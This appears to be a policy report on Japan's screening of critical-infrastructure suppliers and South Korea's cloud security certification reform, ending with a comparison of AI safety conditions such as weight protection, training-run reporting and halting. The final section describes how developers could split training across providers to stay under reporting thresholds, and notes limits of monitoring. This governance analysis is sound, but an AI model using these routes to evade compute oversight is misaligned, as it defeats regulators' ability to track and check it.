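The guidelines call for particular care with equipment from countries under Japanese economic sanctions and from companies that those countries strongly influence. They name no countries and set no limit on foreign ownership. An American cloud company is therefore in a much better position than one from a sanctioned country, but the guidelines do not exempt allies.

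### What suppliers have to disclose

To judge foreign influence, officials need to know who owns and runs each supplier. The operator collects most of this information and puts it in the plan.

| Subject | What the supplier has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Company | Name, representative, address and country of incorporation |
| Owners | Name, nationality and share of everyone who directly holds 5% or more of the votes |
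| Directors | Names, dates of birth and nationalities, with copies of passports or similar documents |
| Foreign-government business | The government's name and share of sales, if such business reached 25% of sales in any of the past three years |
| Manufacturing | The country where the supplier makes the equipment |

For the last-but-one item, "foreign government" includes local governments, central banks and political parties.

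Suppliers that do not want to give the operator copies of their directors' passports can send them directly to the minister, along with the directors' dates of birth and nationalities. They must still submit directors' names, and the names and shares of major owners, through the operator.

Two of the thresholds let large foreign companies reveal less than the table suggests. The ownership rule covers only direct holders, so a Japanese subsidiary that supplies the equipment can name its American parent as the sole owner without disclosing who owns the parent. The 25% rule is also unlikely to apply to a hyperscaler, because even very large contracts with the American government would be a small share of its total sales.

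Disclosure extends down the supply chain. Ministries list the important parts of each critical facility as "component facilities", and the suppliers of those parts must provide the same information. So must maintenance contractors and all subcontractors who do critical maintenance work. Suppliers of unlisted parts don't have to disclose, nor do subcontractors who do other work, such as guarding the facility.

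The rules for later changes depend on the type of change and whether the system is in use. Until a system goes live, the operator must notify the government before changing the system's supplier, functions or protective measures, and officials can review the change. The operator can report a new director or major shareholder at the supplier afterwards. Once the system is running, the operator must report changes to its components, but it no longer has to report changes in the supplier's ownership unless the supplier also has a maintenance contract.

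In Japan, a supplier could pass screening, complete the installation and then accept a new foreign owner without anyone having to tell the minister. Australia's framework is stricter, since a certified provider needs approval before it changes owner.

### Measures an operator can offer

An operator can reduce the risk of a recommendation by showing that it has protected the system. The standard form lists 17 measures for installations and 12 for outsourced maintenance. Japan's Cabinet Office does not expect operators to take all of them, but the measures they take should fit the risk. An operator can tick a box for an equivalent measure if it explains what it did and supplies evidence.

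Many of the installation measures are ordinary good security practice. For example, an operator can test equipment for malicious code and known weaknesses, check who has access to the factory's systems, keep isolated backups, and plan for the supplier withdrawing its support. For maintenance, it can require contractors to keep logs of their work, train their staff, and get the operator's approval before subcontracting.

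The operator can also address foreign control by requiring a supplier, by contract, to disclose its officers, capital ties and factory locations, and to report changes promptly. This partly fills the gap after installation, because the operator would learn of a new owner even if the government did not.

The contract can also require the supplier to tell the operator if a foreign law, or an instruction from someone outside the company, might cause the supplier to break the contract. The form covers tacit instructions as well as explicit ones. This requirement gives the operator a warning but doesn't protect it from the foreign law. A supplier under a foreign secrecy order might be unable to give the warning.

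### When a cloud service counts

The government saw early on that cloud services needed their own explanation. In June 2023, a Cabinet Secretariat progress paper on the new rules listed critical facilities that use the cloud as a subject for technical guidance (*特定社会基盤役務の安定的な提供の確保に関する制度の運用開始に向けた検討状況について*, 2023). The Cabinet Office published the main technical manual in April 2024 (*経済安全保障推進法の特定社会基盤役務の安定的な提供の確保に関する制度の解説*, 2024).

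The Act's definition of a critical facility covers programs as well as physical equipment, so a service delivered over the internet can qualify, depending on what it does for the operator. For a bank's deposit system, the listed components are servers, operating systems, middleware (software that connects other programs) and the applications that process transactions. A cloud company that provides any of these for the deposit system is probably supplying a component. If it provides the complete banking system as a service, it looks more like the supplier of the critical facility itself. The bank's email and payroll can run on the same cloud without notification, because neither is on the ministry's list.

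After the launch, a cloud company still updates software, replaces failed servers and watches for faults. If this work amounts to maintaining or operating the critical facility, the infrastructure operator must also notify the government of the outsourcing.

Operators can skip eight of the installation measures for a component that is registered under ISMAP, the Japanese government's register of cloud services that have met its security requirements for public-sector use. The eight measures cover matters such as vulnerability tests, quality control, factory access and after-sales support. Operators can't skip the supplier's record of legal compliance or the clause on foreign laws, so registration replaces technical checks on the component but doesn't settle questions about foreign influence.

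The rules don't require the cloud to be in Japan. On the form, the operator gives the place where it installs and uses the facility, and the instructions explain how to enter a foreign state or province. An overseas location might count against a plan, but it doesn't disqualify it by itself.

These rules could apply to an AI developer whose model a credit card company uses to detect fraud. Fraud detection is on the list of critical systems for card companies. If a designated card company built a foreign developer's model into that system, the model might count as one of the system's applications, and the developer would then have to disclose its owners and directors. Officials would assess whether someone abroad could use the model to disrupt card payments. They would have no reason under the Act to examine what else the model could do or how the developer trained it.

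### A bank moves its core system to a foreign cloud

Suppose Example Bank has 12 trillion yen in deposits, which makes it a designated operator. It wants to move its deposit and transfer system from its own machines to an American company's cloud, with the main servers near Tokyo and a backup in Singapore. A Japanese systems company will build the new system and maintain it with the help of two subcontractors. The bank plans to switch over on 1 October.

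Only the bank has to notify the government. Its filing with the Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, covers both the new system and the outsourced maintenance. If the bank files on 1 July, the normal waiting period ends on 31 July, but the longest possible extension would run until about 1 November, a month after the planned launch. A cautious bank would file by the end of May and start talking to the agency well before that.

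The Japanese systems company appears in the plan as the supplier of the critical facility and as the maintenance contractor. The cloud company appears as the supplier of components, and possibly as a maintenance subcontractor as well. If the bank's contract is with the cloud company's Japanese subsidiary, the disclosures are fairly modest:

- The subsidiary names its American parent as its owner.
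- Its directors send copies of their passports to the agency.
- The bank records the locations near Tokyo and in Singapore.
- If the service is on the ISMAP register, the bank skips the eight technical measures but still provides evidence on legal compliance and foreign laws.

The cloud company doesn't have to identify its other customers or describe what they compute. The disclosure requirements don't extend to the maker of the chips inside its servers, because the ministry lists the server as the component. They probably don't extend to the data centre's landlord either, unless the landlord's staff help to maintain the bank's system.

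Suppose the agency discovers that a company in a sanctioned country controls one of the two subcontractors. The government recommends that the bank replace that subcontractor. If the bank agrees, it files an amended plan and can launch on time. If it refuses without good reason, the government can order it to replace the subcontractor or halt the move.

The government gives all of these instructions to the bank. It can only tell the bank not to proceed unless the cloud company agrees to some protective measure, which the bank then has to negotiate. It cannot order the cloud company to change its directors, move its engineers to Japan or treat its other customers differently. A hyperscaler that wants Japanese banks as customers may well accept the measure, but it is free to decline and lose the contract.

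The Japanese government has leverage because a designated infrastructure operator, such as a bank, needs its permission to switch on a new system. When a foreign AI developer rents a data centre for its own models, no designated operator is involved, so nobody files a plan for the government to review.

### The record since May 2024

Officials received 972 advance notifications between 17 May 2024 and 31 March 2025, including emergency notifications and major changes to earlier plans. Operators also reported 195 smaller changes after making them. Both figures come from the Cabinet Office's *2024年度 事前届出件数及び事後報告件数*.

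| Ministry or agency | Installations | Maintenance | Total | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, Trade and Industry | 45 | 120 | 165 | 90 |
| Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism | 11 | 82 | 93 | 3 |
| Internal Affairs and Communications | 103 | 225 | 328 | 40 |
| Financial Services Agency and Agriculture | 33 | 353 | 386 | 62 |
| Total | 192 | 780 | 972 | 195 |

Maintenance accounted for 80% of the notifications, so much of the screening concerns the people who maintain the equipment. Its share was highest in finance, where officials received almost 11 maintenance notifications for every installation notification. Banks and insurers outsource much of their computing, and each contract renewal can lead to another notification.

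The published figures don't include screening outcomes. The Cabinet Office's count has no column for recommendations, orders, extended reviews or withdrawn plans. The Financial Services Agency's *経済安全保障上の対応*, a chapter of its annual review, states that the agency advised companies through a consultation desk and screened their plans, but it also gives only the number of notifications and reports.

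These figures therefore cannot show how often screening has changed an operator's choice of supplier. Even if ministers had issued no orders, companies might have dropped risky suppliers during the informal consultations or avoided them from the start. The figures do show that ministries can handle a steady flow of filings about complex systems, but they are little evidence of how well officials examine each filing.

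### Burden, secrecy and subcontractors

Business groups raised objections before the rules took effect. In its response to the draft guidelines, *特定妨害行為の防止による特定社会基盤役務の安定的な提供の確保に関する基本指針（案）に関するパブコメ* (2023), the Japan Association of New Economy asked the government to limit the rules to what was truly necessary and to keep reviewing whether they were still needed. It also wanted transparent and predictable screening, ample time to prepare, and advice for suppliers and contractors as well as operators.

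One of the association's complaints was about the word "introduction", the official term for installation. It asked whether a company would be introducing a critical facility if it used an ordinary free application, or if a single employee did so. The ministries' lists largely settle this, because an employee's use of a free application triggers screening only if the application performs a listed function. The Cabinet Office now defines the date of introduction as the day the system becomes available for the service.

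The government has also reduced some of the paperwork. It made the protective measures flexible, gave credit for ISMAP registration and let suppliers send sensitive documents directly to ministers. The Cabinet Office published a separate explanation for contractors and subcontractors, *Outline of the Essential Infrastructure System* (2025). The first operators had six months between their designation and the start of screening.

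The burden is still considerable for smaller companies. If a maintenance contractor with eight directors uses five subcontractors with four directors each, one notification could require documents for 28 people. The Cabinet Office warns operators that a ministry won't start its review until the suppliers' documents have arrived, so a single late set could delay the whole plan.

The plan needs to give only a subcontractor's name, address and country of incorporation if the operator knows what work the subcontractor will do and when. The operator or the contractor must also confirm that the subcontractor controls access to its workplace and checks its work records for unauthorised activity. This exemption makes long subcontracting chains manageable, but officials may not see who owns a company several levels down. They have to rely on the operator's evidence that it would notice tampering.

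According to the guidelines, detailed criteria would help an attacker design a supplier that passes, but vague criteria could discourage operators from going ahead with sound plans. The government therefore published the general points that officials consider and left the details to consultation. This is a reasonable compromise for the operator, which can ask its ministry about a particular plan.

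The Act gives the operator ten days to answer a recommendation but gives the supplier no right to reply, even if the supplier would lose the contract as a result. Because outcomes aren't published, suppliers also can't learn from earlier decisions. A foreign cloud company that loses a Japanese bank's business may never find out whether the minister objected, an official expressed doubts during a consultation, or the bank preferred a supplier easier to get approved.

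## South Korea's cloud security certification and its 2026 replacement

South Korea examines cloud providers directly, whereas Japan examines them through the banks and electricity companies that use them. South Korea's rules are also more explicit than Australia's about the control plane, the systems that operate and monitor a cloud. A provider handling more than the least sensitive government data must currently keep its control plane in Korea, on separate hardware from its commercial business. The government plans to relax these requirements in the second half of 2027, after which a foreign company could run a Korean ministry's cloud from abroad.

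### Two checks for one market

The Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) is based on Article 23-2 of the Act on the Development of Cloud Computing and Protection of Users. The Act only requires public bodies to give priority consideration to certified services, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. In practice, cloud companies have needed the certificate to enter the public market.

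The Ministry of Science and ICT sets the requirements in a public notice, which it can revise without parliament's approval. The Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA) issues the certificates, which last five years. A provider must also satisfy the National Intelligence Service (NIS), which oversees security measures for public-sector clouds.

Chambers describes the NIS assessment as a condition of getting the certificate, while Korean news reports describe it as a second check that follows certification. Either way, a company has to satisfy two bodies, and companies have complained of double regulation.

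The NIS gets its role from a presidential decree on cyber security, which Chambers says covers attacks on state agencies and public institutions. An English version from the National Intelligence Service (2024) has separate articles on which institutions the decree covers and on detailed guidelines. The guidelines matter most to a cloud company because they contain the rules on where its machines and staff must be.

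### Three tiers since 2023

CSAP originally required every provider to keep its public-sector systems physically separate. The government decided in August 2022 to introduce tiers, and the ministry published a draft that December for about three weeks of comment, as Oh reported in *Administrative Notice for Cloud Security Certification 3-Tier System*. In January 2023 the ministry introduced high, middle and low tiers, based on the importance of the system a public body wants to move to the cloud.

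The low tier, which came first, covers public data that contains no personal information. It lets providers use logical separation, which keeps systems apart with software controls on shared hardware. Before the change took effect, Asia Economy's *Public Cloud Opening Imminent* predicted that this would let foreign companies into the public market, since they used only logical separation in Korea.

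The ministry took another year to propose standards for the high and middle tiers. It published a draft on 6 February 2024, after trial assessments and a comparison with international security standards and FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Revision of Public Notice on Cloud Computing Service Security Certification*.

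### What the middle tier demands

A middle-tier provider must build a separate cloud for the public sector. All of that cloud's systems must run on different hardware from the systems that serve private customers, and all of its systems and operating staff must be in Korea. The NIS presented these rules alongside its proposed changes at a conference in September, according to *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (방, 2026).

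Hyperscalers normally use the same control systems for customers in many countries, and engineers in several time zones take turns monitoring them. To meet the middle-tier rules, a hyperscaler would have to build a small copy of its cloud for the Korean public sector and staff it locally around the clock.

The rules on security products are a further obstacle. A provider's cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting, must have passed the NIS's own validation program. Its firewalls and other security equipment need a Korean certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing such products, and certificates issued in other countries under the same standard don't count.

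These requirements also apply to public bodies' suppliers outside the cloud sector. 방 (2026) reported in *국정원, 보안 제품 국가·공공기관 납품 문호 확대* that the NIS plans to accept internationally certified security products and encryption across the public sector from the second half of 2027. The change for cloud companies is therefore part of a broader opening to foreign technology.

### American providers in the low tier

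AWS obtained a low-tier certificate in 2025, after Google Cloud and Microsoft had obtained theirs. The certificates allowed all three to sell computing for public systems that hold no personal information, such as a website with bus timetables, but not to host tax records or benefit applications.

Korean companies resell much of this computing. In June 2026, a government purchasing system listed six infrastructure services based on AWS, four based on Microsoft's Azure and four based on Google Cloud, according to *문 열린 외산 클라우드, 발 묶인 공공시장* (한, 2026). The sellers included Megazone Cloud, LG CNS and Bespin Global. A ministry that buys one of these services may therefore contract with a Korean reseller while an American company controls the machines.

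The American providers have still played only a limited role in the market. Its leaders have been Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and KT Cloud, which hold middle-tier certificates.

The tiers do not apply to private business. AWS, for example, could rent every chip at the Ulsan data centre to commercial customers without a CSAP certificate.

### The reform of April 2026

On 20 April 2026, the science ministry and the NIS announced they would replace the two checks with a single NIS verification. Companies could then enter the public market without a CSAP certificate. Kim Changseop, a deputy director of the NIS, said the aim was to help companies with dual regulation and to focus on security, according to Asia Economy's *Government Unifies Public Cloud Verification Process*.

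The new verification will be shorter and more technical than CSAP, which also assesses how a company organises its security and manages its staff. The NIS plans to keep only the essential items and concentrate on whether the technology is good enough for public-sector use. This should reduce costs and delays, but it also leaves less room for questions about how a company is run, which many safety requirements for an AI developer would involve.

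According to *공공 클라우드 보안인증, 국정원 단일체제 일원화* (박, 2026), the plan is to publish operating rules and a manual in the first half of 2027 and start verification that July. Existing assessment bodies, such as the Korea Association for ICT Promotion, will continue under the new system.

A public-private committee will review whether the results are fair and valid. Its members will include academics, experts from the agencies involved and people the science ministry recommends. The committee could be an important check, because an intelligence agency will often have reasons to keep its evidence secret. The government has not said whether the committee can overturn results or hear appeals from rejected companies.

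CSAP certificates issued before the new system starts remain valid for their full five years. A certificate issued in June 2027 would last until June 2032, so services approved under the two systems could compete for years. A provider with a low-tier certificate would probably still need the new verification to handle more sensitive data.

The ministry will keep CSAP as a voluntary certificate for private business and make it a module of the general certification for companies' information security management. *Unification of Public Cloud Security Policy in Korea* (2026), by the law firm Yulchon, describes the reform as abolishing CSAP for public-sector use.

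### Sorting the data first

CSAP's tiers depend on the importance of the system, but the new verification will use levels that depend on the data and come from the National Network Security Framework (N2SF). For years, South Korean public bodies protected their internal networks by cutting them off from the internet, which made cloud services and AI tools hard to use, even with harmless data.

N2SF replaces that uniform rule with controls that vary with the data. *Igloo Corporation Targets Public Security Market* (Kim, 2026) reports that new National Cybersecurity Basic Guidelines, which came fully into force on 1 May 2026, moved the public sector in this direction. In June, KISA and the science ministry chose six groups of public institutions and security companies for a project to support N2SF adoption, according to *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts* (Choi, 2026).

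박 (2026), in *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련*, gives the three definitions:

| Level | Definition | Old tier it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Classified (C) | Information that is secret or non-public by law | High |
| Sensitive (S) | Information whose disclosure could harm an agency's work or the interests of people or companies | Middle |
| Open (O) | Everything else | Low |

The old and new levels don't match exactly, because the same system can hold several kinds of data. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), Classified data stays under strict physical isolation with restricted internet access, while agencies can connect Sensitive data to private clouds under verified security controls.

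Each agency must decide which level its data belongs at. Many choose a higher level than necessary because officials fear being blamed for a leak. Agencies also interpret the definitions differently and have few detailed examples to follow. The NIS planned to circulate a draft classification guide by the end of 2026. The guide is based partly on an American standard that lists common types of government data and suggests a level for each.

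The classification guide could affect foreign providers as much as the cloud rules do. The proposed relaxations apply only to Sensitive and Open data, so a ministry that labels most of its files Classified would keep most of the old restrictions.

### A control plane abroad

The NIS's draft revision of its National Cloud Computing Security Guidelines divides a cloud into a data plane, which stores and processes public bodies' data, and a control plane, which creates servers, manages accounts and permissions, and configures the network.

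Under the draft, the data and the servers that process it would stay in Korea, physically separate from private customers' systems. The control plane would need only logical separation and could be abroad, as 최 (2026) first reported in *국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다*. Operating staff could be abroad too. The draft would also accept internationally certified security equipment and AES, the encryption standard that most of the world uses.

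최 attributes the change to growing demand for AI and to a trade dispute with the United States, which had long objected to the rules.

The draft allows foreign operation only if the provider guarantees that what the NIS calls "cyber security activities" can go ahead, which presumably means that Korean officials can investigate incidents and check for threats. The guarantee's practical value depends on details the NIS has not publicly settled. It could require the provider to hand over logs within hours, let Korean investigators into a foreign office, or only answer questions.

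The NIS may also exempt some services from verification altogether. It plans to be flexible with special-purpose clouds, and 방 gives generative AI that handles only open information as an example. A chatbot that answers questions about published tax rules could then avoid verification, however powerful its model. The AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law, deals more directly with how the developer trained and tested the model.

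In late September, the NIS was still collecting comments on the draft from ministries and industry. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, although 최 had reported that it might do so as early as September.

### A government AI service under both sets of rules

Suppose a welfare ministry wants an AI assistant to read benefit applications and draft replies. An American cloud provider offers to run it in a data centre near Seoul. The provider's control plane is in Singapore, and its engineers work there and in the United States.

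The applications contain personal information, so under the old rules the provider would need a middle-tier certificate, and it has only the low-tier one. Under the draft, the ministry would probably label the applications Sensitive because disclosure could harm the applicants. A cautious official might instead cite laws that restrict disclosure and label them Classified, and the relaxed rules would then not apply.

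| Part of the service | Old rules, middle tier | Draft rules, Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | In Korea, on separate hardware | In Korea or abroad, with logical separation |
| Operating staff | In Korea | In Korea or abroad |
| Data servers | In Korea, on separate hardware | In Korea, on separate hardware |
| AI chips | In Korea, on separate hardware | Probably the same, but the details are in dispute |
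| Encryption | Modules the NIS has validated | International standards such as AES also accepted |
| Security equipment | Korean Common Criteria certificate | International certificates also accepted |

Under the old rules, the provider would have to move its control plane and its engineers' work to Korea and probably replace some of its encryption. Under the draft, it could keep all three as they are. It would still have to set aside servers, and probably AI chips, in Korea for public-sector data.

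When an official opens an application, its text stays on the servers near Seoul, where AI chips run the model that drafts the reply. The control plane in Singapore starts the servers, checks the official's permission and records how many chips the ministry is using. It doesn't need the application's text, but it does hold information about which officials have accounts, how the ministry's systems fit together and when they are busy.

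Suppose an engineer in Singapore misconfigures a network setting and the assistant stops working. The applications are safe, but the ministry can't process them. Under the old rules, the faulty system and its operators would be in Korea, where officials could question the operators, whereas the draft would leave officials dependent on the provider's guarantee of cooperation.

Keeping the data servers in Korea makes it easier to recover the ministry's files, but, as in Australia, it doesn't protect against a foreign order to cut off the service.

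The control-plane rule could also matter to frontier AI developers. If a developer wanted to sell its models to Korean ministries from a cluster in Korea, the draft would let it manage the cluster from its home country.

### The dispute over separate AI chips

The draft makes it hard to decide how to treat AI chips. Ordinary cloud servers are cheap enough for a provider to reserve some for the government. But AI chips are much more expensive and often scarce, and a service may need many for a few hours and very few for the rest of the day.

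Edaily's *GPU까지 물리분리?* ("Physical separation even for GPUs?", 2026) reports that in early September, Korean and foreign cloud companies were asking the NIS for different things, and industry and experts were divided over the revision. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most common kind of AI chip.

If the NIS applies its definition of the data plane literally, the chips count as part of it because they process public data. In the welfare ministry's assistant, each application has to pass through the chips' memory in a form the model can read. A flaw in the software that divides a chip between customers could expose that application. Separate chips remove this risk, but they don't stop an attacker who has taken over the control plane.

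The cost depends on who can share the chips. Suppose the ministry needs 80 chips on its busiest mornings but only 20 on average. If it has chips to itself, it must pay for 80, and three-quarters of them sit idle on average. If four ministries with the same pattern share a pool and are never busy at the same time, they need 80 chips for the busy one and 20 for each of the others, or 140 in total, compared with 320 if each had its own.

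The draft seems to allow a pool of this kind, because it requires data systems reserved for the public sector but doesn't mention separate systems for each agency. A pool would make physical separation much cheaper, though still more expensive than sharing systems with commercial customers. Ministries might also wait longer for new models if a developer had to install each one on a small public-sector cluster first.

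The rule could also cause problems for Korean providers. NHN Cloud has installed 7,656 Nvidia B200 chips in Seoul under a government program and supplies them to public bodies, universities, researchers and industry, according to Digital Today. About 4,000 of the chips form a single cluster. If the NIS required public and private users to be strictly separated, NHN Cloud might have to divide that cluster or limit who uses it for government data.

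Korean cloud companies have asked the NIS to specify requirements for each component, including AI chips. They also want to know how the rules treat online marketplaces, software services, and connections to outside services through application programming interfaces (APIs). API connections are especially important for AI. If the welfare ministry's assistant sent its questions to a model elsewhere through an API, the public data would leave the protected servers each time, unless the rules treated the model's chips as part of the data plane.

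Until the NIS answers these questions, public bodies, assessors and providers may interpret the rules differently. A company could design a service, buy the chips and then discover during verification that it had separated them incorrectly. The companies have therefore asked for a consultation procedure to check designs early in development, much as Japanese operators discuss their plans with a ministry before filing.

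### The Korean companies' case

Korean cloud companies spent years investing in the local data centres, security equipment, staff and physically separate public-sector systems that the government had asked for. On 26 August, they met through their industry association to discuss the revision. They feared that the new rules would make much of that investment worthless, as 한 (2026) reported in *국가 클라우드 보안 개편에 업계 '촉각'*.

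A company that built a separate control plane in Korea can't recover that money when a competitor no longer has to build one. It may also have to spend more to fit the new division between data and control. One employee said the draft would require companies to move and redesign a large part of their infrastructure. Even if they can reuse the equipment, they may have to migrate systems and have them verified again.

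The companies also object to unequal treatment. A hyperscaler can spread the cost of its foreign control plane over customers around the world, while a Korean company has paid for a dedicated one to serve a much smaller market. One company's representative argued that foreign providers should adapt to the existing rules, and that their failure to meet those rules is no reason for the government to change them. *공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나* (한, 2026) also quotes companies as accepting foreign competition if everyone has to meet the same standards.

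On paper, the draft applies the same standards to everyone. A Korean company could also use logical separation and save money by running its government and commercial clouds from one control plane. The complaint is stronger when it is about the transition, because the government required an expensive investment and now plans to reward competitors that didn't make it. If the government later asks cloud companies to build something costly for AI security, they may wait to see whether the requirement lasts.

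The companies also argue that the science ministry or the NIS might not be able to investigate a fault in a foreign control plane as thoroughly as one in Korea, though they accept that logical separation can be secure. This argument serves their commercial interests, but the reform does have this drawback. The guarantee in the draft is meant to address it, and the companies can reasonably ask what happens if a provider breaks its promise or a foreign law prevents it from cooperating.

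The Korean industry is divided. According to Choi's *Korean Cloud Companies Discuss Public Market Opening*, when the ministry prepared the low tier, large cloud companies such as Naver and KT feared losing the public market to Amazon and Microsoft, while smaller software companies and companies that manage other providers' clouds hoped for new business. Resellers that now offer AWS, Azure and Google Cloud to public bodies have an obvious reason to welcome the draft.

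The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint about unequal treatment. Its April announcement had already met some of the industry's demands. Existing certificates remain valid, companies have a year to prepare, and the NIS promised to keep talking to them and to limit the burden. These measures do not compensate companies for control planes they no longer need. The companies have also asked, among other things, for credit for systems that have already passed CSAP, so that assessors would examine only what has changed.

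### A late start

The government had planned to finish the revised guidelines by the end of June 2026 and then allow a year before the new verification became compulsory, but it missed the June deadline. If the NIS issues the guidelines in January 2027 and allows the full year it promised, the verification can't become compulsory until January 2028, after the planned start in the second half of 2027. To start on time, the government would have to shorten the preparation period or count it from an earlier date.

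People in the industry told 한 in June that the delay might also lead public bodies to postpone moving to the cloud until they knew the rules, and that some might keep their old server rooms running. A representative of a foreign cloud company welcomed the direction of the reform but said its effect would depend on the detailed criteria. AWS and SK Telecom expect to open the Ulsan data centre in the second half of 2027, so they may have to decide before the NIS publishes its manual how to separate any public-sector servers and AI chips there.

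## Which AI safety conditions the three regimes already check

A host that wants AI conditions on a cluster like the one in Ulsan can reuse some of what its officials already check for government data and essential services. How much it can reuse depends on the condition. A host might want six:

- Weight protection: the developer and its suppliers can keep a model's weights from an attacker of a stated strength.
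- Customer identification and training reports: whoever supplies the computing verifies who its large customers are, and the government learns of training runs above a stated size.
- Incident reporting: companies tell a named authority within a fixed time when a model, or the security around it, fails in a way that harms outsiders or could have.
- Outside access: independent evaluators or inspectors can examine the site, the records or the model.
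- Halting: someone with authority can stop a particular workload within a fixed time.
- Ownership and location: the host limits who may own or control the suppliers, and where machines, staff and control systems may be.

### Protecting the weights

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are part of a model's weights, so a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but says AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

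Specialists grade protection by the attacker it can stop. RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states. The newest SL5 design, in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is for sites that run finished models. It splits the site into isolated parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction.

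Control over outgoing data helps protect model weights from theft because the weights are large. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the only outgoing connection carries 10 megabits per second. A thief using the whole connection would need about 18 days to copy them, and the model's ordinary answers could not be sent during that time.

Protecting model weights requires every layer of the cluster to comply. The data-centre provider guards the building, the operator of the servers secures the control plane, and the developer decides which employees can reach the weights. Good evidence would include staff vetting records, access logs, wiring plans and the results of test attacks. An inspector can examine most of this without learning what the developer is computing, so weight protection is the easiest technical condition to add to an existing security regime.

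The difficulty is finding a suitable standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence material and for equipment that leaks electromagnetic signals. Those rules are for more sensitive material than the PROTECTED data that Australian certification covers. NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. Its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is a draft that identifies threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in phases. Governments could then write that standard into their purchasing rules. A host that wanted a condition now would probably have to choose a level below SL5 and specify the tests itself.

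### Large customers and large training runs

Banks check their customers to help governments find money launderers, and researchers have proposed a similar role for cloud providers. The newest research is mostly about how far this works once a model is in use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict running models and finds that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. The rating is generous because it covers only whether the technology exists, and it assumes a cooperative company and users of no more than medium skill. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

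In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues give cloud providers four roles: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They argue that a provider could probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a large job is training a model or running one. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not tell what data went into the training or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

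Training reports need a threshold, usually a number of arithmetic operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recounts that a US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, set it at 10²⁶. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips, each doing 500 trillion useful operations a second. Together they do 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 46 days, or 56 million chip-hours. A provider can count chip-hours without looking at what the customer computes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for providers to do this and set warnings at fractions of the threshold. In this example, a warning at half the threshold would come after about 23 days.

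In the same example, a developer could avoid a report by dividing the work equally between two providers. Each would count 28 million chip-hours, which is below the threshold. Rahman notes that better methods for training across scattered hardware are making such splits more feasible, although developers still prefer large clusters. A developer could also train the model less and use more compute for each answer. Ansari describes a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations but might take only 10²⁴ with heavy use of compute after training. The example cluster would finish that training in about 11 hours.

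Privacy law is another obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites criticism that customer identification conflicts with other rules on cloud providers, and questions whether automated monitoring of customers' activity would be legal or commercially viable at the necessary scale. Counting chip-hours raises fewer of these problems than reading customers' requests, so it is a good place for a host to start.

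The cloud provider is mainly responsible for meeting this condition, using details supplied by the developer. The evidence would be identity documents, ownership records and usage logs that officials could inspect, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes. At Western Downs, the only cloud provider might be Anthropic itself. Heim and colleagues would treat such a developer as its own provider, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. But the government would then rely on records from the company it was trying to check.

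### Incidents, inspections, halts and owners

A cloud provider can report a break-in to its control plane, but usually only the developer can report that a model did something harmful, because only the developer keeps and reads the record of the model's actions. To show compliance, a company would need logs showing when it detected the problem, understood it and told the authority.

Outsiders need different access at each layer. A building inspector needs a pass and an escort, an auditor of the control plane needs usage records, and an evaluator of the model needs to run it, preferably without the usual safeguards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network traffic and preserves evidence for later checks. The device would help inspectors establish what a cluster had done, but somebody would still have to decide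 which work was acceptable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a cruder test, checking only that chips are not doing large training runs, on the grounds that people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to ban dangerous development specifically.

Inspectors could also ask for the developer's own safety documents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. Unlike a lease or an electricity bill, even an imperfect safety case would give an inspector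 specific claims about risk to test.

The halting condition applies to whoever controls the servers or the software that runs the model, and the natural evidence is a timed drill. The ownership and location conditions apply to every layer and are the easiest to document, using share registers, directors' passports, contracts and lists of sites.

### How the six compare with existing checks

| Condition | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
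|---|---|---|---|
| Weight protection | Partial: staff clearances, physical security and data protection for certified services | Partial: measures against tampering, with disruption as the legal test | Partial: separation, encryption and approved security products in public-sector clouds |
| Customers and training runs | Sanctions screening of customers; no training reports | Disclosure about suppliers, not their customers; no training reports | No equivalent |
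| Incident reporting | Circumstances that may harm a certified provider's security or operations | Changes to equipment and suppliers, not harm by a model | Security of the provider's own cloud, not harm by a model |
| Outside access | Assessors examine sites and documents, not models | Officials can inspect designated operators, not models | Assessors examine clouds, not models |
| Halting | No test; the government can end its contract | No test; the minister can block a new system and order measures later | No test |
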